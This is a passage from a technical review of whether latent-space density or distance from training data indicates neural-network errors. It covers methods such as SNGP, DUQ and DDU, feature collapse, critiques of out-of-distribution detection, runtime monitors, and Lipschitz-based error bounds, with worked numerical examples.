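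This is advice about how to act in ignorance, and it doesn't imply that the model will be wrong. If the labels aren't chosen to make the model fail, the confident prediction has the lower expected penalty once the model is right more than about 55% of the time. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, an ordinary network still classified 72.9% of artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, so uniform predictions would have been a poor choice. The advice wouldn't apply to these images if they counted as inside the domain, but someone has to decide where the domain ends, because distance alone doesn't determine that. The argument works best for cases like the weather chatbot, where usually none of the available labels is correct for an unfamiliar request.

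The formula requires an estimate of whether x lies inside the domain. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model must be *distance aware*, meaning that some measure of its uncertainty grows with x's distance from the training data. An ordinary classifier is not distance aware, because its confidence depends on x's distance from the decision boundaries.

Their formal definition uses the average squared distance from x to all the training data, which can't be quite what they want. In the two-class example, this average is 6 at the origin, 10 at the centre of a class and 26 at (2, 4), so the sparse strip between the classes counts as closest to the data. Their method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), doesn't have this defect. It replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance depends mainly on nearby training points.

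They tested SNGP on a language task much like their example. A model learned to assign requests to 150 services and then had to recognise requests that fitted none of them. SNGP recognised these with an AUROC of 0.969, against 0.897 for the ordinary model. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.153 to 0.090, almost as low as the 0.087 of an ensemble of ten models. Taking account of distance therefore made the model's confidence match its accuracy more closely on these images, though the experiment doesn't show which individual errors SNGP caught.

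A later paper on the same method, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), makes a more modest claim. It describes distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary as equally important, and suggests that one may combine them.

### Distance to class centroids

A few months before SNGP, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, had built distance into the classifier itself. Their method, DUQ, gives each class c a *centroid* e_c, a point that represents the class. If f(x) is the latent representation of x, the score for class c is

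K_c(x) = exp( −‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) )

Here W_c is a matrix that the network learns for the class, n is the number of entries in the centroid vector, and σ controls how fast the score falls with distance. The score is 1 at the centroid and approaches 0 far away. Training pushes each example towards the centroid of its class and away from the others, while each centroid follows a running average of its class's examples. The network predicts the class with the highest score. If the highest score is low, the input resembles none of the classes. A softmax cannot show this, because its probabilities add up to one.

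Mukhoti and colleagues object that DUQ confuses two kinds of uncertainty. An ambiguous digit may fall halfway between two centroids, and because the score decays so quickly with distance, the digit can score as low as a picture of a shoe. van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge having no formal way to separate the two cases. DUQ is also hard to train. When Kotelevskii and colleagues first tried it on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it did not converge to a usable model. They blamed the penalty that DUQ adds to the loss to stop the network from merging different inputs.

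### Feature collapse and the two-sided constraint

van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced the term *feature collapse* for this merging. A classifier has no incentive to preserve differences that don't help it to classify its training data, and merging can even improve accuracy. Once it has happened, a better density estimate is of no use, since the difference between the inputs is no longer there. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates this to neural collapse, the tendency of trained classifiers to give all members of a class nearly identical representations.

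DUQ, SNGP and DDU all try to prevent it by encouraging a two-sided Lipschitz constraint. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

where d is a distance between inputs, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound requires *sensitivity*: inputs that differ must also differ in the latent space, so the network cannot merge them. The upper bound requires *smoothness*: a small change to an input cannot move its representation far, so trivial noise won't make a familiar image look strange. The upper bound isn't enough on its own, because a network that maps every input to the same point satisfies it perfectly.

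DUQ encourages both bounds by penalising the network when the gradient of its summed class scores with respect to the input is much larger or smaller than one. With this penalty, its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN rose from 0.861 to 0.927, while its accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the improvement speculative, since the penalty does nothing about directions in which the scores don't change, and the network could still merge inputs that differ along those directions. They chose the strength of the penalty by how well the uncertainty separated right from wrong predictions on familiar images, and found that the same setting also worked well for detecting unfamiliar ones.

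SNGP and DDU use *spectral normalisation*, which limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. It relies on residual connections, where a block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If the correction changes at most α times as fast as the input, with α below one, the block multiplies the distance between two inputs by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α. Over L blocks, the bounds are (1 − α)ᴸ and (1 + α)ᴸ.

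These guarantees are weak in a deep network, so the case for the constraint is mostly empirical. With 12 blocks and α = 0.5, distances could shrink about 4,000-fold or grow 130-fold. Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit on the weights to 3 for Dirty-MNIST, and at that value the theorem guarantees no lower bound. Most image networks also compress their input, and no continuous function can turn the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 640 features without giving some different inputs the same features. The lower bound can therefore hold only among images that actually occur, if at all.

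Mukhoti and colleagues trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 and measured how well different scores separated CIFAR-10 test images from images from three other datasets. They averaged the AUROCs over 25 training runs.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| Latent density without the constraint | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
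| DDU (latent density with the constraint) | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, total entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU did better than the other single networks on all three datasets and about as well as the ensemble, with no loss of accuracy. On a harder ImageNet test, however, it scored only about 0.6. A simple density seems to be enough without the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP.

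The paper's clearest evidence that feature collapse held back earlier density methods comes from a test in which networks trained on Dirty-MNIST had to flag pictures of clothing as unfamiliar. Density scored 0.714 in LeNet, a small early network, and 0.890 in VGG-16, a deeper one without residual connections. It scored 0.999 in a residual network with spectral normalisation. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that density does not reliably capture epistemic uncertainty without the constraint.

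The CIFAR-10 results only partly support this. The unconstrained network already scored 0.961 on SVHN, so the constraint added only 0.018. Residual connections can't explain why Postels and colleagues reached only 0.736, because their network had them too. LeNet and VGG-16 also differ from the residual network in ways other than sensitivity, and adding spectral normalisation to VGG-16 made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

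A second criticism is that one fitted density should not be used for both kinds of uncertainty, because the Gaussians that best describe where the data lie generally don't give the best class probabilities. When Mukhoti and colleagues used their Gaussians to classify CIFAR-10 images, accuracy hardly changed, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.2 to 4.1 percentage points. This is why DDU keeps the softmax for ambiguous inputs.

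Later researchers have adopted the constraint in several forms:

- *OCCUQ* (2025) combines it with latent density to estimate uncertainty in three-dimensional maps for self-driving cars.
- *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses it to keep Gaussian processes on top of neural networks from becoming overconfident.
- *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds both bounds into the design of the network, which makes DUQ's penalty unnecessary.
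- *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) reports that bounds that are too tight harm both the model's flexibility and its uncertainty estimates.

The last of these findings reflects a conflict that van Amersfoort and colleagues had already described. Suppose an input has two features, x₁ and x₂, both usually between about −3 and 3, and the label depends only on the sign of x₁. Whether a model should flag the input (1, 1000) depends on what x₂ represents. The model should flag it if x₂ is a medical measurement, because the value is alarming, but is right to ignore the value if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data are the same in both cases, so they can't show which response is correct.

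A sensitive network preserves x₂ either way. The lower bound makes density a better measure of distance, but it can make density less informative about performance, because the network has to represent changes that don't affect whether its answer is right. For example, a network that satisfied the bound for pixel distance would have to represent the shifted digit from the previous section differently from the original, even if it still classified both correctly. Liu and colleagues want d to measure differences in meaning instead, which would avoid the problem, but spectral normalisation does not supply such a distance.

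### Latent distance as a test of unfamiliarity

The distance view requires, at a minimum, that latent distance reliably show when an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it doesn't. They say latent distance shows whether an input produces unusual features in a given classifier, not whether the input comes from a different distribution.

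In their simplest demonstration, they trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly, but the Mahalanobis distance separated images of dogs from those of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. This result also counts against the generalisation view, because the network has no dog class and therefore misclassifies every dog.

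Li and colleagues also studied four networks trained on ImageNet. To measure how much information the features contained, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of another collection. This "oracle" was trained on examples of the unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. On the harder collections, it still couldn't separate held-out images cleanly. They call the remaining error irreducible. That claim is too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might do better. Still, the best of the six practical scores they compared did worse than the oracle.

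Irrelevant features also made the Mahalanobis distance worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the familiar and unfamiliar features together, and kept whichever number of components (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the distance its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The features contained useful differences that variation in other directions had obscured. But finding the right directions required the unfamiliar images, and the components that worked best for one collection made the distance worse at detecting others.

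A better density estimate does not necessarily improve the detection of unfamiliar images. In one experiment, researchers fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the covariance with the identity matrix, which ignores the shape of the feature distribution. The Gaussians fit the familiar images increasingly poorly, yet detection steadily improved.

The best test for unfamiliarity is a ratio, p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar), and latent density supplies only the denominator. Suppose familiar data follow a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar data one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The points −2 and 2 have the same density under the familiar curve, but the ratio is about 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2, so only the point at 2 is suspicious. Zhang and Wischik also defend the ratio as the principled score in *Falsehoods that ML researchers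 believe about OOD detection*. Changing the coordinates doesn't affect the ratio, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection doesn't apply to it. However, using the ratio requires an assumption about what the unfamiliar data look like.

Li and colleagues also object to using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited training data, uncertainty about a model's parameters disappears, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. In one of their experiments, a classifier with an explicit distribution over its last-layer weights became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew. This objection doesn't apply to latent density, which stays low outside the region the training data covers, however much data one collects inside it. But epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data, and uncertainty measured by density doesn't shrink for these inputs. Density is therefore more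 suitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs than for measuring epistemic uncertainty, which is how Mukhoti and colleagues used it.

### What a defender can answer

A defender of DDU can point out that the dog experiment used an ordinary ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation, and that DDU is meant to prevent this kind of overlap. DDU's score of 0.913 on CIFAR-100 shows that density can detect fairly similar photographs. However, the network in that test had learned ten classes, including cats and dogs, so it had to preserve many more differences. A fairer test would be to train a network with spectral normalisation on the three classes and then show it dogs. Spectral normalisation treats all differences between inputs alike, so it is hard to predict how much it would help.

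Some of the test images may also be wrongly labelled as unfamiliar. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark in which one of the supposedly unfamiliar classes had been in the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) examined the supposedly unfamiliar images that a detector most confidently accepted as ImageNet images, and found that many did show ImageNet objects or closely related ones. One was a picture of waffles that the network had assigned to the class "waffle iron". The paper also cites evidence of substantial overlap between ImageNet and Textures, one of the collections that Li and colleagues used, so some of the errors in their results may be correct answers.

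This reply is only a partial explanation, because mislabelled test images can't explain the result for dogs, which the network had never seen in training. *Decodable but Not Detectable* also confirms on other data that detectors do much worse than an oracle with access to unfamiliar examples.

Larger models are another possible solution, because a network trained on more varied images is more likely to preserve differences between inputs. Li and colleagues agree that this helps, but slowly. Even with the largest model they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on their hardest dataset.

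Defenders of this view can also make a weaker claim, that low density is a useful warning even though high density proves little. Feature collapse makes unfamiliar inputs look familiar, so it causes missed warnings, not false ones. A low density still means that the network's features for an input are unusual and that the training data contain little evidence about them. That may be reason enough for a chatbot to hand the request to a person, if it can.

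Whether such a warning should lower one's estimate of the model's accuracy is a separate question. *probly*, a software package and benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), uses the detection of unfamiliar images as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, as most of this research does. It also measured how well each method selected which ImageNet predictions to withhold. An ordinary network was highly competitive at that task, although ensembles and several other methods clearly outperformed it at detecting unfamiliar images.

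## The view that density cannot tell whether a prediction is right

A network makes an error when its answer differs from the true answer, and latent density is calculated from neither. Sceptics therefore conclude that density can reveal errors only under further assumptions. Much of their case comes from work on related problems, such as detecting a network's mistakes during use and finding anomalies in data.

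### Changing the error without changing the density

The layers up to the chosen one form the *feature extractor*, which turns inputs into latent representations. The *output layer* turns those into predictions. If the extractor and the training inputs stay the same, so does the density at every point in the latent space. But replacing the output layer or changing the true labels can make the predictions much better or worse.

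In the earlier example, two Gaussian classes are centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and the classifier decides by the horizontal coordinate. The points (2, 1) and (2, −1) have the same density, 0.048, in every row of this table.

| | Error at (2, 1) | Error at (2, −1) | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original output layer and labels | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2.3% |
| Output layer reversed | 99.97% | 99.97% | 97.7% |
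| Output layer decides by the vertical coordinate | 0.03% | 99.97% | 50% |
| Original output layer, true labels swapped below the horizontal axis | 0.03% | 99.97% | 50% |

Softmax confidence wouldn't reveal the reversed layer either, since reversing the layer leaves confidence unchanged. But other changes to the output layer can affect confidence. If all of that layer's weights were zero, both classes would get 50% everywhere and the softmax entropy would be at its maximum, while the density would be unchanged.

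Postels and colleagues grouped the training images by predicted label before fitting Gaussians to each group, so the output layer does affect their density estimate. But reversing the layer only swaps the names of the groups. A layer that divides the points along a different line changes the groups, but the Gaussians still estimate the density of the same points, and the better they fit, the less the division affects the estimate.

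Developers often train one large extractor and fit several small output layers to it for different tasks. A photograph of a dog then has one latent density, even if one output layer identifies the breed correctly and another gets the dog's age wrong. *Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* (2026), which concerns the labelling of points in laser scans, estimates density without the network, using only the features and labels of the training points, and calls the result "model independent". The paper trains three versions of a network, which may disagree about a point, but the point has only one score, which the paper interprets as a measure of how unusual the local geometry is.

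The correct label for the same input can also change. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), this is common in tabular data, where missing variables and hidden confounders alter the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, two people of the same age and occupation may earn different amounts in different regions, and a model can't account for this if region isn't among its inputs. This is less of a problem with images, because people label them consistently.

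No score computed only from the inputs and the network can show whether the true labels have changed, and this includes confidence and ensemble disagreement. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) assume that we know the full training distribution of inputs and labels, p_s(x, y), and the full distribution of new inputs, p_t(x). They prove that we can then determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs if and only if our assumptions allow only one p_t(y | x), the relation between the new inputs and their labels.

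A made-up clinic illustrates the problem. Half of its training patients have flu. Fever occurs in 90% of patients with flu and 30% of the others, so 60% of all patients have a fever. A model that diagnoses flu whenever there is a fever is right for 80% of them. Later, the share of patients with a fever rises to 84%, which could happen in two ways:

- An epidemic has raised the share of patients with flu to 90%, and each illness causes fever as often as before. The model's accuracy rises to 88%.
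- A nurse has begun to refer more people with a fever, and such a patient has flu as often as before. The accuracy falls to 77%.

The inputs are the same in both cases, so any density estimated from them is the same. The new patients are even slightly more typical of the training data on average, because fever was already the more common state. More patients without a diagnosis wouldn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that more unlabelled inputs determine the input distribution more precisely but can't show which labelling mechanism produced the data.

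Both papers stress that assumptions can make the problem solvable. One is *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels doesn't, as with the nurse. One can then estimate the error rate on new inputs by weighting each error on familiar inputs by p_t(x)/p_s(x). Density helps here only by weighting errors already found by checking labels. The method also requires new inputs to fall where training inputs can occur. Outside that region, estimating the error rate requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how quickly the error can change with distance.

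The proof doesn't rule out scores that work on the changes people usually encounter. Garg and colleagues built one. They set a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar images below it equals the model's error rate on those images. They then use the share of new images below that threshold as the predicted error rate. The method's estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods on a range of image and language datasets. A defender of density could likewise hope that it works on most real changes, but would need comparable results to show this.

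### The extractor was trained on labels

The natural reply is that training adjusts the extractor and the output layer together until they reproduce the labels, rather than choosing the output layer at random. The labels therefore influence where the extractor puts each input. A network that learns to distinguish 3s from 8s moves them apart in its latent space, and a digit it can't identify may fall in the sparse region between them.

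This reply restores a plausible link between density and error, but only for the task the extractor was trained on and only while the labels follow the pattern of the training data. It doesn't apply to a second output layer for an unrelated task, or to labels that change later. The labels also give no information about regions without training data, such as the area around the point (2, 4) in the two-class example.

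The density at a given layer also depends only on the layers before it. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, compared networks with simple classifiers applied at various layers and found that networks which fail to generalise memorise their training data only in the last layers. A density from an earlier layer may therefore fail to distinguish a network that generalises from one that doesn't. They also suggest that a network generalises if it treats new data as a nearest-neighbour classifier would, but such a classifier uses the neighbours' labels, which density ignores.

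### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, approach the question from safety engineering. They study *runtime monitors*, components that accept or reject each prediction while a network is in use. If Ω(x) is the true answer for an input x, the *model scope* of a network f is the set of inputs on which it is right:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

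A perfect monitor accepts all and only the inputs in D_f, whereas a perfect OOD detector accepts every input from the training distribution, regardless of which network is in use.

Two networks with different scopes need different monitors. Suppose f and f′ are each right on 90% of inputs, and each is right on 6% of all inputs where the other is wrong. On each of those 12% of inputs, a shared monitor must either reject one network's correct answer or accept the other's wrong one. Postels and colleagues likewise require a measure of uncertainty to depend on the model. Latent density partly meets this requirement because each network has its own latent space. But two networks that share an extractor have the same density, even though their scopes may be very different.

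*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) proposes a similar standard. It redefines "in-distribution" images as those for which the model's prediction matches what people expect, so a monitor should reject a familiar image that the model gets wrong.

The ordinary definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) also leaves unclear how much an image must change to count as OOD. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR10 images in steps, and the accuracy of a 34-layer residual network fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. If the first step counts as OOD, a perfect OOD detector rejects about four correct predictions for every wrong one at that level. If it doesn't, the detector accepts every prediction at that level, though nearly 20% are wrong.

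To measure the difference between the two tasks, they paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and SVHN) with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained *adversarial* images, which are altered to make the network fail. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and check how well it caught the networks' errors.

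With new classes, a perfect OOD detector caught fewer than 93% of the errors in the median scenario, because it accepted every familiar image that the network had misclassified. All its rejections were justified, since a network can't be right about a class it doesn't have. With altered and adversarial images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions. For example, going by its accuracies, the 34-layer network makes about 5,110 errors on 10,000 original CIFAR10 images and 10,000 at the third brightness level. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the brightened images, which catches 4,480 of the errors, or 88%, but 55% of the predictions it rejects are correct.

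The share of errors caught depends on the mix of images. With 10,000 familiar CIFAR10 images and 10,000 images of new classes, the detector would catch 94% of this network's errors. With only 1,000 images of new classes, the same detector would catch 61% of the same network's errors. Whatever the mix, even perfect OOD detection misses every error on familiar images.

This experiment doesn't show how well latent density itself would do. Density is an imperfect OOD detector, and some of its mistakes could help it catch errors, for instance if it gave low values to familiar images that the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues therefore also compared six real monitors, including the Mahalanobis distance in the last layer before classification. They tested every pair of monitors for consistent differences across the 54 scenarios, first at detecting unfamiliar images and then at detecting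 errors, and the results differed. Outside-the-Box, which rejects any input outside the smallest boxes that contain the training features, clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead in detecting unfamiliar images. An engineer who relies on a benchmark for OOD detection can therefore choose the wrong monitor for catching errors.

*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found a similar difference among 16 methods on medical images that contained rulers or annotations. Methods based on latent features were typically better than confidence at detecting the unfamiliar images, but worse at detecting wrong predictions.

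Guérin and colleagues also found some support for the reply that an extractor trained on labels captures information about errors. Their 34-layer network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR10 training images. In a two-dimensional map of the latent space, many of these lay far from the compact clusters of correctly classified images. They warn against relying on such maps, so they refitted Outside-the-Box using only correctly classified training images. On average, it then caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and about 68% of its rejections were still justified. The gain was consistent but small, and it came from knowing which training predictions were wrong, which can't be determined from density alone.

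### Recoding the latent space

Density has a further weakness, which doesn't depend on labels. A change of coordinates can alter which of two inputs is denser without affecting any prediction, and a one-dimensional example shows how. If a latent space has a single coordinate z with density p, and an invertible function g recodes it as w = g(z), the earlier formula for a change of coordinates becomes

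q(w) = p(z) / |g′(z)|

where g′ is the slope of g.

Suppose z lies between 0 and 1, and its density is 0.4 in the lower half and 1.6 in the upper half. Now recode it as

w = z/4 + 3.75 · max(0, z − 0.5)

This function has a slope of 1/4 in the lower half and 4 in the upper half. The next layer can recover z exactly by computing

z = 4w − 3.75 · max(0, w − 0.125)

Both formulas use only operations found in ordinary networks. Everything after that step receives the same z as before, so every prediction stays the same. The densities of two points, A and B, have nevertheless traded places:

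| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Original coordinate z | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Density of z | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Recoded coordinate w | 0.0625 | 1.125 |
| Density of w | 1.6 | 0.4 |

If low density meant that a prediction was probably wrong, we would suspect A in the first version of the network and B in the second, although both versions make the same errors. Using ranks instead of raw densities doesn't help, because the recoding moves A from the 0th percentile of the training data's densities to the 80th, and B from the 20th to the 0th.

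Le Lan and Dinh propose the principle that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently powerful model, whether an input is judged anomalous shouldn't depend on which invertible coordinates describe it. Density violates this principle even under familiar changes of coordinates. A three-dimensional Gaussian is densest at its centre, but in spherical coordinates (a distance from the centre and two angles) the density falls to zero there, because the formula gains a factor of the squared distance.

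Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, the problem remains even if the network is trained so that its latent representations follow a known distribution, such as a standard Gaussian. For any two points, there is a continuous, invertible recoding that swaps their densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. To construct it, they first warp the distribution until it is uniform, then rotate the space around the midpoint of the two points. The rotation is a half-turn at the two points' distance from the midpoint, so the points swap places, and it decreases to zero further out. It preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and reversing the warp restores the Gaussian. The problem also remains if the representation contains only information relevant to the task.

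So one can't tell which of two models generalises better by comparing the densities they assign to an input, whether as raw values or as ranks.

A defender can again reply that training has fixed each network's coordinates, so they aren't arbitrary. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, offer some theoretical support. They consider models that score each label y by multiplying the latent representation f(x) with a vector g(y) for that label, and pass the scores through a softmax. In such a model, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of labels a and b is

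(g(a) − g(b))ᵀ f(x)

If two models make identical predictions, they agree on this number for every pair of labels. With M latent dimensions and enough labels, M such pairs give M independent linear equations. Solving them shows that one model's latent representations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Such a transformation preserves the ranking of densities, so the reversal of A and B can't happen in the last hidden layer of these models. The ranking is preserved for both the true density and fitted Gaussians, but ordinary nearest-neighbour distances can change order when the transformation stretches one direction more than another.

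The result requires at least one more label than there are latent dimensions. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 features falls far short. Language models usually meet the condition because they have so many labels, one for each token (a word or word fragment). GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and on the order of a thousand dimensions.

The predictions must also match exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two models can make almost identical predictions while no linear transformation relates their latent representations. In their construction, the second model arranges its latent clusters differently and its label vectors to match. Lengthening the label vectors in both models then makes all predictions nearly certain, so the models differ only in the tiny probabilities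 of the wrong labels, which barely affect the measured distance between the models. Nielsen and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between networks trained on CIFAR-10 that performed similarly well. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, so the problem may shrink as models grow.

The reply does answer the objection that a single network's coordinates are arbitrary, but those coordinates may still be unsuited to judging inputs. Li and colleagues argue that a network learns its features without reference to unfamiliar data, and a medical example shows how this can cause problems. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions using photographs without ink marks, then tested whether various scores could detect photographs with ink. The Mahalanobis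 distance had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, although red looks more like the lesions. Recolouring a different kind of object, the colour charts in the photographs, showed that differences between the photographs did not explain the effect of colour.

Anthony and colleagues attribute the problem to how the training data are distributed in latent space. Colour differences in the unfamiliar objects mostly moved images along directions in which the training images already varied widely, and the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to such directions. Removing these directions from the features reduced the gap for several methods. In tests of 40 methods on seven benchmarks, methods based on latent features were more sensitive to colour than those based on confidence. Photographs with black ink still tended to lie closer to the training data than those with red ink, even though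 training had fixed the coordinates.

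## When being far from the training data implies a larger error

Density alone can't show whether a prediction is right, because the true labels can change while the density stays the same. But if neither the model's answer nor the true answer can change faster than some fixed rate across the latent space, a point close to a training example can't have a much larger error than that example.

### The nearest-neighbour bound

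Let z be the latent representation of a new input, g(z) the model's output, t(z) the true answer, and z₀ the closest training point. One can get from g(z) to t(z) in three steps, by way of the model's output and the true answer at z₀, so

|g(z) − t(z)| ≤ |g(z) − g(z₀)| + |g(z₀) − t(z₀)| + |t(z₀) − t(z)|

The middle term is the model's error at the training point. The other two depend on how fast the model and the truth can change. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. With constants L_g for the model and L_t for the truth,

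error at z ≤ error at z₀ + (L_g + L_t) · ‖z − z₀‖

Suppose the model's output changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the true value t(z) changes by at most 3, and the error at the training point is 0.1. The error is then at most 1.1 at a distance of 0.2 and at most 10.1 at a distance of 2. If t(z) is the mean of a noisy quantity, the excess risk under squared error is the square of this error, so squaring the bound gives a bound on the excess risk.

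Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, call a version of this bound "trivial". They give the model and the truth the same constant L, so they multiply the distance by 2L, and they add the largest possible noise. The bound is easy to derive, but it requires L_t, and we cannot determine from any finite set of examples how fast the truth changes between them.

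We can tighten the bound by using the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the model and the truth, g − t, which is never larger than L_g + L_t and may be much smaller. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses this version to decide where a robot can trust a learned model of its own motion. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the largest training error is 0.1161, every point in the interval is within 0.3633 of a training point, and the difference changes by at most 0.1919 per unit. The error anywhere in the interval is therefore at most 0.1161 + 0.1919 × 0.3633, or about 0.186.

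To estimate the constant, they draw many pairs of samples, compute how steeply the error changes between the samples in each pair, and extrapolate from the steepest slopes to an upper limit that holds with a chosen probability. Distance from the training data can then bound the error, but only if the samples come from the region where the robot will use the model and someone has measured the true outcomes there.

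The bound also requires the true answer to be a smooth function t(z) of the *latent representation* z. If feature collapse gives two inputs with different correct answers the same z, no such function exists. If their representations are very close but not identical, t(z) exists but L_t is huge. Answers that differ by 1 at a latent distance of 0.001 require L_t to be at least 1,000, which makes the bound useless at ordinary distances. Class labels cause the same problem because they jump from one value to another at a boundary. For a classifier, t(z) therefore has to be a class probability that changes gradually.

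Doubling every activation doubles the distances but halves both Lipschitz constants, so the bound stays the same. The same rescaling changes the density enormously, as the first section showed. Error depends on distance relative to how fast the model and the true function change, and density contains no information about how fast the true function changes.

Even with both constants known, the bound is only an upper limit. It implies that the error is small close to a training point with a small error, but not that the error is large far away. The bound therefore supports the reverse of the weaker claim that defenders of the distance view can make, which is that low density is a warning but high density proves little.

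### From density to distance

The bound contains a distance, so using it with a density requires a conversion. In m dimensions, a ball of radius r has volume V_m · rᵐ, where V_m is the volume of a ball of radius one. If the density is roughly constant inside the ball, about n · p(z) · V_m · rᵐ of n training points fall in it. Setting this number to one gives the typical distance to the nearest training point:

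r ≈ (n · V_m · p(z))^(−1/m)

The exponent −1/m makes distance respond very weakly to density when there are many dimensions.

| Dimensions | Increase in distance when density drops 100-fold | Drop in density that doubles the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10-fold | 4-fold |
| 10 | 58% | about 1,000-fold |
| 20 | 26% | about a million-fold |
| 512 | 0.9% | about 10¹⁵⁴-fold |

The last row corresponds to the penultimate layer of a common image network. If the data filled all 512 dimensions, an input with a hundredth of the usual density would be only slightly farther from its nearest training point, and the bound on its error would barely change. Even if the log-density dropped by 100, which is a factor of about 10⁴³ in density, the distance would increase by only 22%. Large differences in density in a wide layer are therefore poor evidence of large differences in distance.

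Adding training data reduces the guaranteed error slowly when the data has many dimensions. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) gives a guarantee for models that predict by averaging nearby training answers. To bring the expected error down to ε in d dimensions, the required number of examples grows roughly as 1/ε^(d+2). Halving the error in 20 dimensions therefore takes about four million times as much data. *DNNR* (2022) calculates that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 on a standard artificial dataset would take around 10¹⁵ training points. With a realistic 10,000 training points, the guarantees were far too pessimistic, but test points with smaller guaranteed errors tended to have smaller actual errors, so such guarantees can still be useful for ranking inputs.

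The outlook for wide layers is less bleak because m should count only the directions in which the data vary, and there may be far fewer of these than activations. But the fitted density then depends partly on how much the estimator smooths the data, as in the regression experiment of Postels and colleagues.

Second, the formula assumes that the density is roughly constant around z, which is not true at the edge of the data. In the two-class example from the first section, with 1,000 training points, the formula puts the nearest neighbour of (2, 4) about 3.4 units away. But the expected number of training points within a given radius of (2, 4) reaches one at about 1.3 units, because the density rises steeply towards the class below.

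Outside the data, a kernel density estimate has a more direct relation to distance. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, prove that the negative logarithm of a density made of Gaussian bumps is, up to scaling and a constant, a smoothed version of the squared distance to the data. It follows that, with bumps of width h,

distance to nearest training point ≤ h · √(2 log(p_max / p(z)))

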